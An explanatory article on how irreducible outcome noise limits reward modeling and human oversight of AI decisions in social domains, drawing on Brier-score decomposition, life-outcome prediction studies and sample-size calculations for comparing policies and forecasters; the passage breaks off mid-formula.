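# How irreducible outcome noise limits reward modeling and oversight in social domains

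## What is outcome noise, and why does it matter for judging an AI?

Outcome noise is the variation in results that remains after accounting for everything knowable at the time of a decision. For example, two people with the same qualifications may start similar jobs, and one may be laid off months later because the firm lost a contract. Managers and auditors have to allow for such chance events when they judge other people's decisions. Chance also affects how AI systems are trained, because developers score what the systems do and train them on the scores. In hiring, lending, public policy or negotiation, the obvious thing to score is the outcome, which depends partly on chance. An overseer (the person, institution or system that judges an AI's decisions) therefore has to work out how much of the AI's good or bad record is due to the quality of its decisions.

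An AI might assign applicants to job-training programmes. Suppose a good assignment policy gets 62% of them into work and a slightly worse one gets 60%. Over 100,000 applicants, the better policy gets 2,000 more people into work, but comparing one applicant from each policy gives very little evidence about which policy is better. If the two applicants' luck is independent, both find work or neither does in 52.4% of such pairs. Only the better policy's applicant finds work in 24.8% of pairs, and only the worse policy's applicant does in 22.8%.

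Any single assignment falls into one of four cases. The statistician Mark Otto, in Amstat News' *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (2026), gives each a name:

| | Applicant finds work | Applicant does not |
|---|---|---|
| Good assignment | deserved win | bad beat |
| Poor assignment | dumb luck | just deserts |

Otto thinks dumb luck does the most damage, because a flawed process is rewarded before anyone notices the flaw. An AI that learns from results has the same problem, since a poor assignment that happens to work out gets the same reward as a good one. Poker players call judging a decision by its outcome "resulting", and the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) treats it as a cognitive bias called outcome bias.

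The rows of the table differ in decision quality, which is how good a choice was in expectation, given what the decision-maker could have known at the time. Ronald Howard, who helped found decision analysis in the 1960s, said in Stanford Engineering's *Stanford Professor Ron Howard shares honors for pioneering ‘decision analysis’*, "You can't rate the quality of the decision from the quality of the outcome." In poker, the right play is the one most likely to win, even if its chance is only 51%, and a player who keeps making plays with those odds will lose nearly half of them.

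Writing for managers, Walls (2016) calls a decision good if it is logically consistent with the decision-maker's alternatives, information and values. That standard is a little lenient for an AI, because a system could reason impeccably from a false belief about which programmes lead to jobs and still meet it. Under the National Academies guide, a good decision also requires factual competence, which means that the beliefs behind the choice have to fit how the world works.

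### Irreducible, given what?

The words "could have known" are important, and Howard included the idea in his notation. According to Stanford MS&E's *Engineering good decisions*, he wrote probabilities with an ampersand that stood for a person's state of information, a habit he took from Edwin Jaynes.

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which no further information available at the time would remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which more data, better measurement or better reasoning would remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two guesses between "head" and "tail", one about the result of a coin toss and the other about the meaning of the Swahili word "kichwa". A person may feel just as unsure about the word as about the coin, but could look the word up in a dictionary.

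The line between the two can move, though. A fair die is the standard example of pure chance, but *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the roll can also be treated as a physical process. Hüllermeier and Waegeman likewise show that two groups that overlap on one measurement may separate completely once the analyst adds a second, so a model can learn what had looked like chance.

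Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, split the error in predicting social outcomes into four parts. Three are epistemic: the model has the wrong form, the data describe people badly or omit something that matters, or the model learned from a mismeasured outcome. The fourth is aleatoric. An analyst who compares predictions with results sees only the total error, so what remains under today's best model is irreducible only given today's data and methods. Yan and Rahal write that claims of irreducibility are "entirely conditional on information sets". One of their examples is research on life trajectories, where *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) counts the differences between children who look identical in the data as irreducible. Better data might tell those children apart. Yan and Rahal conclude that nobody can say how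 close prediction has come to its ceiling, since that would require knowing that no epistemic error remained.

Some researchers reserve the word "aleatoric" for uncertainty that would remain even with perfect data and a perfect model. Nobody can measure that uncertainty, but we don't need to measure it to judge a decision. The useful benchmark is what was knowable when the AI made its choice. If the failing firm's accounts were private, its collapse counts as noise for an assignment made in January, even though its accountant may have seen it coming. Both aleatoric uncertainty and outcome noise are well defined only relative to a stated set of information.

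An AI that knows more than its overseer therefore faces less noise. Suppose a group of applicants look alike in the overseer's files, and 62% of them find work. The AI has also read their interview transcripts and can use them to divide the group into equal halves, one with an 82% chance of finding work and the other with a 42% chance. The AI can then predict part of what the overseer attributes to luck. If it treats two of these applicants differently, the overseer can't tell from the files alone whether it has a good reason.

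More data does not always help the side that knows less. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that some epistemic uncertainty remains no matter how much data comes from the usual source, though data from another source can quickly reduce it. If every applicant without a school certificate has so far gone to the welding course, a million more such records would not show how these applicants would do in the nursing course, but a small trial placing some of them there would.

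### What a reward can check

In the kind of training discussed here, software gives an AI's output a numerical score, called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. One source of rewards is a reward model, which learns from judgments or results to predict how good an AI's output is. Developers then use it to train or grade the AI. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), an analysis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes the usual reward model as a stand-in for human judges that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. An outcome reward is instead based on what happened after the AI's answer or action.

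Judging an answer in mathematics need not involve luck. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) sets the reward for a checkable answer at 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it does not, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists one advantage of such checks as a program returning the same score every time. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is an extreme case. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude found it, and Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as roughly 17 million lines of code, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A day later, the community around Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof and gets the same result each time, declared its "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed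 in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

A hiring decision has no such check. The employer can record after a year whether the new employee stayed, and that record may be as certain as a computer's check of a proof, but it verifies only the result. The same person, hired on the same information, might have had a different result. *What Broke & Why* advises developers to make a task verifiable wherever possible. For job training, this means replacing the question "was this a good assignment?" with "did the applicant find work?", and outcome noise often gives the two questions different answers.

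Forecasting shows the difference between checking an outcome and judging a forecast. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) train a language model to state probabilities for future events in politics, economics and business. They hide from it everything published after the forecast date and compute the reward once the event has resolved. Anyone can look up who won an election, but that single result can't settle whether 70% was the right probability to state beforehand.

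### Scoring a probability

Many results together can show more than a single result can, including whether a forecaster is calibrated. For example, events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is a fairly weak test. An overseer who gives every applicant in the group above a 62% chance is calibrated, and so is the AI that gives one half 82% and the other half 42%, but the AI's forecasts are far more useful to anyone who has to assign places.

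A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the probability they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, which addressed a long dispute over how to grade weather forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with being the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The squaring is essential because, if the score were the unsquared difference, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect 0.42 from saying 70% and a better score, 0.30, from saying 100%.

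Let p be the true probability of an event and q the forecast. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q².

Adding and subtracting p² splits this into two terms:

**p(1 − p) + (q − p)²**

The first term does not contain q. It is noise, and nobody who has only the information behind p can avoid it. The second term is the forecaster's own error. It vanishes only when q equals p, which is also why the Brier score is proper. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, an honest forecast and an overconfident one compare as follows:

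| Forecast q | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | about 0.294 |

Overconfidence worsens the 99% forecaster's score by about 0.084 on average, but in seven cases out of ten the event happens and that forecaster gets the better score. An overseer who compared the two forecasters one event at a time would usually prefer the overconfident one.

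The formula also uses the true probability of the event, which the overseer does not know. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) applies the same formula to medical forecasts and stresses that a patient's true probability is unobservable, because the clinician sees only whether the event occurred. A record of scores therefore estimates only the sum of the two terms, and a bad total may reflect a bad forecaster or a hard question. This makes scores from different populations a poor basis for ranking forecasters. In Hoessly's simulations, forecasts that matched the true risks exactly had a median score of 0.167, not 0, when those risks ranged evenly between 0 and 1. In a medical setting with more predictable outcomes, forecasts that were all 0.1 too high scored 0.064.

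In the job-training example, the noise term is much larger than the term for the AI's error. For applicants with a 62% chance of work, the noise term is 0.2356, and an AI that predicts 60% instead of 62% adds 0.0004.

The size of that noise term depends on what the forecaster knows. The overseer who sees only the files can do no better than forecasting 62% for everyone, which gives an expected score of 0.2356. The AI that has read the transcripts can achieve 0.1956, the average of 0.82 × 0.18 and 0.42 × 0.58. The difference of 0.04 is noise only for the overseer. In *The role of the information set for forecasting*, Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove the general result that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, correct forecasts from a larger set of information score at least as well on average, and strictly better unless the extra information leaves the forecasts unchanged. The theorem assumes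 that the forecaster draws the right conclusions, so an AI that misreads the transcripts can easily do worse than an overseer who never saw them.

### Disagreement and bad records

Two other things make the data on an AI's decisions look erratic, and people often call them noise as well.

Disagreement about values differs from outcome noise because more results would not settle it. Suppose one overseer wants as many applicants as possible in work, while another cares most about the long-term unemployed and would accept only 60% of all applicants in work in order to help them. The two may agree on every probability and still disagree about what counts as success. The National Academies guide accordingly lists value competence separately from factual competence. Reward models that learn from human preferences have the same problem. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes research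 in which preferences varied between people and contexts, which has motivated personalised or group-aware reward models in place of one general scorer. Averaging over lucky and unlucky results estimates a real probability, but when judges want different things, their average is a compromise that perhaps none of them holds.

The other is error in recording the result. In Yan and Rahal's notation, the recorded outcome is the true outcome, which already includes chance, plus a separate measurement error. For example, an employment register that leaves out the self-employed records some successes as failures. A better register would fix that, but it would not make the applicants' true outcomes less variable. Much of the research on "noisy rewards" in AI training deals with recording errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reviews several studies on mathematics and code in which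 a faulty checker gives the wrong mark to an answer that is definitely right or wrong. Turtel and colleagues face both problems, because a court ruling is uncertain on the day of the forecast and the separate language model that later looks up the ruling can get it wrong.

Luck averages out over enough cases, but recording errors may not. Suppose the better policy steers more people into self-employment, so the register misses 10% of its successes but only 5% of the other policy's. The better policy's recorded success rate is then 55.8% instead of 62%, and the other's is 57% instead of 60%. More applicants make the overseer more confident in the wrong ranking.

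## How unpredictable are human and social outcomes?

Social scientists measure outcome noise indirectly, by collecting information about many people, waiting some years, and seeing how well the best available forecasters can predict what happened to each person. For most life outcomes tested this way, the forecasts are only a little better than predicting the average for everyone.

The usual measure is R², which compares a forecaster's squared error with the error from forecasting the average for everybody. A perfect forecaster gets 1, one no better than the average gets 0, and a worse one gets less than 0. For yes-or-no outcomes the squared error is the Brier score, so we can calculate R² for the job-training example. Forecasting 62% for every applicant gives an expected Brier score of 0.2356 and an R² of 0. The AI that can tell the 82% half from the 42% half gets an expected score of 0.1956,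 which is an R² of 0.17. Forecasts of most of the life outcomes below have a lower R².

### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known test, a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. The data came from a study that had followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000. Interviewers had spoken to parents, carers, teachers and eventually the children in five rounds up to age 9, and researchers had also visited homes and tested the children. The contest data contained 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families. Teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit, the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether the main carer had been laid off, and whether the main carer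 had taken part in job training.

The age-15 interviews were complete, but nobody outside the study had seen the results. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* reports that the organisers released results for 2,121 families so that teams could train their models, used 530 more for a public leaderboard and held back 1,591 until the end. In all, 160 teams made valid submissions, many with machine-learning methods built for prediction. Their task was slightly easier than real forecasting, because they could learn from other families' results at age 15.

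The best submissions reached an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression did almost as well and beat many of the submissions. It used four variables chosen by a specialist: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or a close proxy.

A forecast with an R² of 0.05 can still be useful. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* reports that 23% of carers in the training data had taken part in job training. A calibrated forecaster who could divide the carers into two halves, one with a 32% chance of taking part and the other with a 14% chance, would have an R² of about 0.05. That forecast would help an agency decide whom to contact first, though it would be of little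 help in predicting what any one carer will do.

The teams' predictions also resembled one another. For every outcome, even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth, and all the teams missed badly on the same few families. Garip (2020), in *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us*, asks whether the surveys left out something essential about those families. They may have, but the same pattern would appear even if they hadn't. Only 6% of households in the training data had been evicted. If every team predicts a risk of about 6% for every household, every team will have a squared error of about 0.88 for each household that is evicted.

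### Hundreds of outcomes, and a whole country

Six outcomes cover only a small part of what can happen to a family. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (October 2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from household income to how often the teenager ate breakfast. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome on data from 2,121 families. They chose the best model on one part of the data and scored it on another, so that lucky selection would not inflate its score.

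The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the winning model did no better than predicting the average. Compared with a regression on a single, automatically selected variable, the winning models raised R² by a median of 0.01. Because the whole procedure was automatic, a team working by hand on one outcome might have done better. On the five outcomes that both studies covered, however, the scores were close to those of the Challenge winners.

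Both results come from a few thousand American families. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with far more data, in which 147 researchers were asked to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using information up to the end of 2020. The teams first used a survey panel that included 1,382 people with known outcomes. Some then used government registers, which cover income, education, work, housing, benefits and family ties for the whole target population of about 6 million, mostly since the mid-1990s.

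The contest used a score called F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two rates: how many of the people the model picked did have a child, and how many of the people who had a child the model picked. The best model in each part of the contest did as follows:

| Data | Picked people who had a child | New parents whom the model picked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | 55% | 64% | 0.59 |
| Survey | 91% | 66% | 0.76 |

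Births were more common in the survey sample than in the register sample (22% against 15%), which raises F1. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for that, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, which was still no worse than the register model's. Both winners were ensembles of decision trees, an established technique. Two newer approaches, a transformer trained on sequences of life events and a language model that read each person's records as text, scored 0.57 on the registers.

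### Where the error comes from

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, the published version of the 2023 preprint, explain these failures by splitting the expected squared error into two parts:

**expected squared error = variance among people who look identical in the data + squared error in estimating their average**

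They call the first term irreducible error and the second learning error. For a yes-or-no outcome, these correspond to the noise term and the error term of the Brier score. The first term is irreducible only for a fixed list of variables.

The researchers interviewed 40 families from the Challenge data to find out what the variables did not capture. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the winning model had predicted, and the main interviewer did not know which children those were. The interviews pointed to three sources of irreducible error.

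Some outcomes depended on events that happened after the data were collected. A girl whom the paper calls Bella had a stable childhood, with married parents in steady work. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella struggled at school and later dropped out. A smaller change affected Charles's grades. For one term he took his online classes from the basement and played video games there, and his grade average was 1.75 against a prediction of 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement.

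Other events happened early enough for the survey to record, but it had no questions about them. When Lola was young, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning, and her grandparents provided health insurance and an address in a better school district. Her grade point average was 3.75, well above the 3.04 the model predicted.

The survey also measured some things too coarsely. Children rated how close they felt to their mothers, and Hennessey chose the lowest option, "not very close". In the interview she described physical fights with her mother, who sometimes put her out of the house. The model could not distinguish her from children whose mothers were merely distant, and it predicted an average of 2.71 for her when her actual average was 1.25.

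For someone making a decision about these children at age 9, only the later events were outcome noise in the strict sense. No caseworker could have allowed for the death of Bella's father. A good caseworker might well have known about Lola's neighbour or Hennessey's home life, and would then have faced less noise than the survey data suggest. But the interviews can't show how much each source contributes overall. It is also easy to find a story that explains a bad result once it is known, and many children who lose a father stay in school.

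The cause of learning error is simpler. There are too few families for so many variables. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be more possible combinations than people who have ever lived. Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who cuts the list to 1,000 variables and allows them to interact only in pairs. That still leaves 500,500 quantities to estimate from 2,121 families.

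### Noise that social processes create

The noise described so far comes from events in separate lives. People also copy one another, which can turn a small early accident into a large difference in results. This effect is hard to study because history happens only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this problem by running several histories side by side in the Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*.

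The experimenters recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to hear, rate and download. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The experimenters randomly divided everyone else among eight "worlds", where participants could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts began at zero. Since the songs were the same and the groups differed only by chance, the difference in a song's market share between worlds measured how unpredictable its success was.

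Success was more unpredictable in the worlds where people could see the counts than among people who chose independently. It was also more unequal, with the popular songs taking a larger share. Both effects grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Quality, which the researchers measured by a song's popularity in the independent group, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any outcome was possible for the songs in between.

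No extra information about the songs or the listeners would have removed this unpredictability, because the worlds did not differ in either. If a record company's AI had picked ten of the songs to promote, the same picks could have looked good in one world and poor in another. The researchers expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and media attention.

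Copying also makes luck harder to average out. The comparison of two job-training applicants assumed their luck was independent. If employers hire from the welding course because other employers have done so, an early chance event can improve or hurt the prospects of everyone the AI sends there.

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) studied how messages spread on Twitter through chains of reposts. They had a huge number of examples and unusually informative variables, including how the same content had done before, but their best model explained less than half of the variance in how far messages spread.

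They also discuss an earlier Twitter model that had an R² of only 0.34 for individual messages but was extremely well calibrated, with predicted and actual sizes matching almost perfectly on average. They take this to imply that at least part of the error is built into the process. Calibration is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a forecaster with poor information can also be calibrated, like the overseer who gives every applicant a 62% chance.

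### How to estimate a ceiling

Martin and colleagues define a precise ceiling on prediction. They use "skill" to mean all the stable qualities that affect success, and F to mean the share of the variance in success that remains among cases with equal skill. The best possible R² is then 1 − F. F ranges from 0, when skill decides everything, to 1, when luck decides everything and prediction is impossible. Nobody observes skill directly, so researchers have to estimate F indirectly.

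The most convincing way to estimate the limit on how well an outcome can be predicted is to rerun the process, as Music Lab did, but nobody can rerun a person's career. Another way is to find many people with identical data and measure how much their outcomes vary. This estimates the limit only for that set of variables, and it works only when there are few of them. The Fragile Families Challenge had 12,942 variables, so no two families matched on all of them.

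A third way is to simulate the chance events that researchers already understand. Sivak and colleagues did this for births, using probabilities from medical research. They drew a large artificial population from the ages, partnership statuses and intentions of 1,231 women in the Dutch survey. Simulated people with a partner and a wish for a child tried to conceive, with random differences in fertility, and each pregnancy had some chance of ending in a loss. A few births came from failed contraception. Everyone else had no children. The researchers then fitted a model using all three characteristics that mattered in the simulation, so any mistakes it made were due to chance.

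That model's F1 was 0.94 on a simulated population the size of the survey, assuming failed contraception accounts for 1% of births. If it accounts for all the births that Dutch parents describe as unplanned, about 17%, the F1 falls to 0.86. The best model on the real survey scored 0.76. Very roughly, chance events of the kind simulated account for 0.06 to 0.14 of the real survey model's 0.24 shortfall from a perfect score.

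Genetic or health data might raise this ceiling by predicting some of what the simulation treats as luck. Including the break-ups, job losses and changes of mind that the simulation leaves out would lower it. Sivak and colleagues think the estimate is probably too high overall.

Martin and colleagues also simulated products spreading through an artificial network similar to Twitter. A forecaster with perfect knowledge of the network and the products could predict much better than any real model had. Small errors in judging a product's quality, or slight differences in quality between products, sharply lowered this limit on accuracy. They concluded that the practical limit is probably close to what their real model had achieved.

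A model's low score is no substitute for any of these methods. If a model reaches an R² of 0.17 on new data, the ceiling must be at least about 0.17, but a low score sets no upper limit. The best layoff predictions in the Challenge had an R² of about 0.05, which we would expect if layoffs were almost pure luck or if the survey had missed whatever decides them. Adding teams does not show which explanation is right, because all 160 worked from the same variables. Sara McLanahan, one of the paper's authors, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack important variables. She thought it was too early to know which.

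### Would richer data lower the noise?

Yan and Rahal are the most optimistic that better data will improve predictions. They write that life trajectories "may be trivial to predict in the future". They point out that researchers have only recently been able to measure some kinds of biological data, and that new methods can extract information from unusual sources such as children's essays. They also worry that calling outcomes unpredictable will discourage policies that could prevent bad ones.

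The Dutch contest is a good test of this view, because "richer data" can mean more people or more information about each person. Adding people helped very little. The register model improved only marginally after about 100,000 of its roughly 4 million training cases, and the survey model's gains shrank after about 1,000. This fits Lundberg and colleagues' formula, in which extra cases reduce learning error but not irreducible error.

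Asking people whether and when they intended to have a child helped much more. A model that used only their survey answers to this question had an F1 score of 0.64, which most of the teams' survey models failed to beat. When Sivak and colleagues removed these answers from two strong models, performance dropped substantially. The survey and register data also complemented each other. Feeding the register model's predictions into the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 for people with both kinds of data.

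Cantrell and colleagues found a similar case when predicting teenagers' height. The best single variable, the child's sex, gave an R² of 0.33. Adding the child's height percentile at age 9 raised the R² to 0.62, which matched the best of thousands of models.

Text may also be useful for prediction. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) reports the result in its title, based on essays by members of a British cohort born in 1958. When the researchers repeated the analysis on the 1,618 people with complete information, the accuracy varied more but the findings held. However, the study covered only one country and one birth year, and ability and schooling are among a person's steadier characteristics, so the result does not show whether essays would help predict an event such as a layoff.

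Yan and Rahal are right that today's scores are not the limit of what can be predicted, and the gap between the Dutch models and the simulated ceiling supports them. But the improvements came from a few well-chosen facts about each person, and adding more records helped little. This suggests that asking applicants about their plans could improve the job-training AI's predictions more than a million extra employment records would. Even so, better questions at the start would not have revealed that Bella's father was going to die.

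### More and less predictable outcomes

Among the 484 outcomes that Cantrell and colleagues tested, the most predictable were mostly physical characteristics and family circumstances that change slowly. The table gives the R² for some of them, predicted six years ahead:

| Outcome at age 15 | Winning model | Best single variable |
|---|---|---|
| Carer married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
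| Teenager's body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Doctor's diagnosis of asthma | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Household income from food stamps in the past year | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Median of all 484 outcomes | 0.03 | – |

In most of these rows, nearly all the predictive accuracy comes from one variable. Lundberg and colleagues had expected exceptions like these, where an earlier measurement of an outcome predicts the later one well. The Challenge teams could hardly predict layoffs and evictions, which are sudden events.

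Outcomes about a parent alone were more predictable (median R² of 0.11) than outcomes about the teenager alone (0.02). Scales that combine several survey answers were also more predictable than other outcomes (0.06 against 0.02), probably because chance variation in the separate answers partly cancels out. Charles's grades over four years would have been a fairer target than his grades in the one bad term. These are weak tendencies, and each group contains both predictable and unpredictable outcomes.

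Predictability also depends on how the outcome is defined. Yan and Rahal note that predicting whether someone will have a child is a different problem from predicting when, and that a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections from now. Cantrell and colleagues also expect accuracy to fall as the horizon lengthens, because small differences between people have time to grow and more events can intervene, but they say researchers still need to measure how fast it falls. Many of the models that US social services use look only weeks or months ahead, so they may do better than these six-year forecasts. But those models have to predict a later period than the one they were trained on, and the old patterns may no longer hold.

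Forecasts improve a great deal once the process has started. For example, a film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total takings. Martin and colleagues call the use of such early results "peeking" and distinguish it from true advance prediction because it cannot help someone decide which film to make. An overseer of the job-training AI could peek by checking after a month which applicants have had interviews, and would then predict the year's results much better than the AI could have done when it assigned the places. The AI did not have that information when it made the decision, so its failure to use it does not show poor judgment.

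## How many outcomes does it take to tell a good decision-maker from a worse one?

Luck can hide the quality of a single decision, but it averages out over many decisions if their results are independent. This happens slowly, so an overseer needs about 9,300 applicants for each policy to tell the 62% job-training policy from the 60% one.

### Comparing two success rates

Suppose the overseer decides at random which policy handles each applicant, until each has handled n people, and then compares the shares who found work. Each result is 1 or 0 and has variance p(1 − p), where p is the chance of finding work. Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the variance of the difference between two averages is the sum of their variances. The square root of that sum is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the measured gap:

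**standard error = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}**

With 1,000 applicants for each policy, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, which is larger than the 2-point gap the overseer is trying to measure.

How large a measured gap counts as evidence is a matter of convention. At 5% significance, a test of two equally good policies wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time, which means ignoring any gap smaller than 1.96 standard errors. With 80% power, the test detects a real gap 80% of the time, and for that the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. The true gap must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

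**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. For the two policies, this is 7.85 × 0.4756 / 0.0004, or about 9,300. Smaller trials do much worse:

| Applicants for each policy | Chance that the worse policy places more people | Chance that the test detects the better policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 15% |
| 3,200 | 5% | 37% |
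| 9,300 | 0.3% | 80% |

An overseer who has to adopt one of the policies could pick the one with the better results so far, and would be right about 95% of the time after 3,200 applicants per policy. But the overseer would pick one this way even if the policies were equally good, so the choice can't show that one of them is better.

Because the gap is squared in the formula, halving it roughly quadruples the number of applicants needed. Telling 62% from 61% takes about 37,000 applicants for each policy, and telling 62% from 61.5% takes about 148,000.

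### Comparing two forecasters

If the AI also states each applicant's chance of finding work, the overseer can score those forecasts. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates how often luck would make the worse forecaster score better. If each event has a true probability of 0.5, a perfect forecaster says 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25 every time. A forecaster who is off by 10 points and says 60% scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it does not, for an average of 0.26. The error worsens the score by an average of 0.01 per question, while luck moves it by 0.1 in either direction.

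Over N questions, luck in the average score has a standard deviation of 0.1/√N. After 100 questions this is 0.01, equal to the penalty, so the worse forecaster needs more than one standard deviation of good luck to win, which happens about 16% of the time. After 400 questions it needs more than two, and the chance falls to about 2%. These figures use the bell curve as an approximation. For 100 questions, the exact chance is 14% that the worse forecaster wins, which requires at least 56 of the events to happen, and 5% that the two tie, which requires exactly 55. The overseer would need about 785 questions to meet the standard set for the two policies.

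The error worsens the expected Brier score so little because the penalty is proportional to the square of the error, which is tiny when the error is small. The effect of luck shrinks only in proportion to the error itself. Halving the error therefore cuts the penalty to a quarter but the effect of luck only to a half, so the overseer needs four times as many questions to detect it, just as with success rates.

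In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so the overseer has to compare two imperfect forecasters. Let their forecasts for an event be q and r, and let X be the result, 1 or 0. The difference between their scores is

(q − X)² − (r − X)² = q² − r² − 2(q − r)X.

Only the last term depends on the result. Since X has variance p(1 − p), the difference on one question has variance 4p(1 − p)(q − r)². For the average over N independent questions, the variance is

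**(1/N²) × the sum over all questions of 4p(1 − p)(q − r)²**

This still contains the unknown p, but MacKay points out that 4p(1 − p) is never more than 1. If two forecasters typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the gap between their average scores is therefore at most δ/√N. For forecasters who typically differ by 0.1, that is at most 0.01 over 100 questions, so a gap of more than 0.02 is unlikely to be luck. MacKay won a departmental contest to forecast the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup, finishing 0.002 ahead of a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds. MacKay concludes that the winner "had probably got lucky".

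Good forecasters are the hardest to rank because the same reduction in typical error improves their scores less. Going from 20 points to 15 lowers expected squared error by 0.0175 per question, but going from 5 points to 0 lowers it by only 0.0025. In *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, Aldous and Bruss (2020) report that over 100 questions, a forecaster with a typical error of 15 points beats one with a typical error of 20 about 75% of the time.

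Aldous and Bruss also show that the loss usually grows with the square of the error for decisions as well as scores. In one of their examples, a couple chooses between an outdoor and an indoor wedding venue with only a rough estimate of the chance of rain. A small error in the estimate changes their choice only if the two venues are nearly equally good, and then the wrong choice does little harm. Similarly, an AI that slightly misjudges applicants' chances will send some to the wrong programme, but mostly those who would have done about as well in either. Aldous and Bruss exclude unlikely events with large consequences from this argument.

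Tests of AI forecasters are often too small for the differences they are looking for. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, designed a benchmark that compares an AI's Brier score with that of the market price on Polymarket, where people bet on future events. They assume that the AI's forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 points and that the test looks only for an improvement, which takes fewer questions than looking for a difference in either direction:

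| AI's true advantage in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also simulated the benchmark with about 350 questions. Three of the simulated AIs based their forecasts on the true probabilities instead of the market price. All three beat the market, by 0.003 to 0.005, but none by a statistically significant margin. They conclude that ranking AIs this close in performance would take years.

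*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) had the same difficulty with real questions. It tested whether language models forecast better after deliberating with one another, using four set-ups and the 202 questions available from a forecasting tournament. It measured accuracy by log loss, another proper score, and the smallest difference it could reliably detect ranged from 0.023 to 0.061, depending on the set-up. The differences it observed were between 0.008 and 0.022, and only one was statistically significant. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) uses 287 questions to compare agents built on eight leading models. Even if all 287 were independent and had a true probability of 0.5, a test at 5% significance would fail about 60% of the time to distinguish a perfect forecaster from one who was always off by 10 percentage points.

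### Results that share a cause

These numbers all hold only if one person's luck is independent of another's. If a car factory closes, everyone the AI has placed in that town is affected at once, and their results are weaker evidence about the policy than the same number of results from separate towns.

Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. If any two of N results have a correlation of ρ, the N results carry as much information as

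**N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]**

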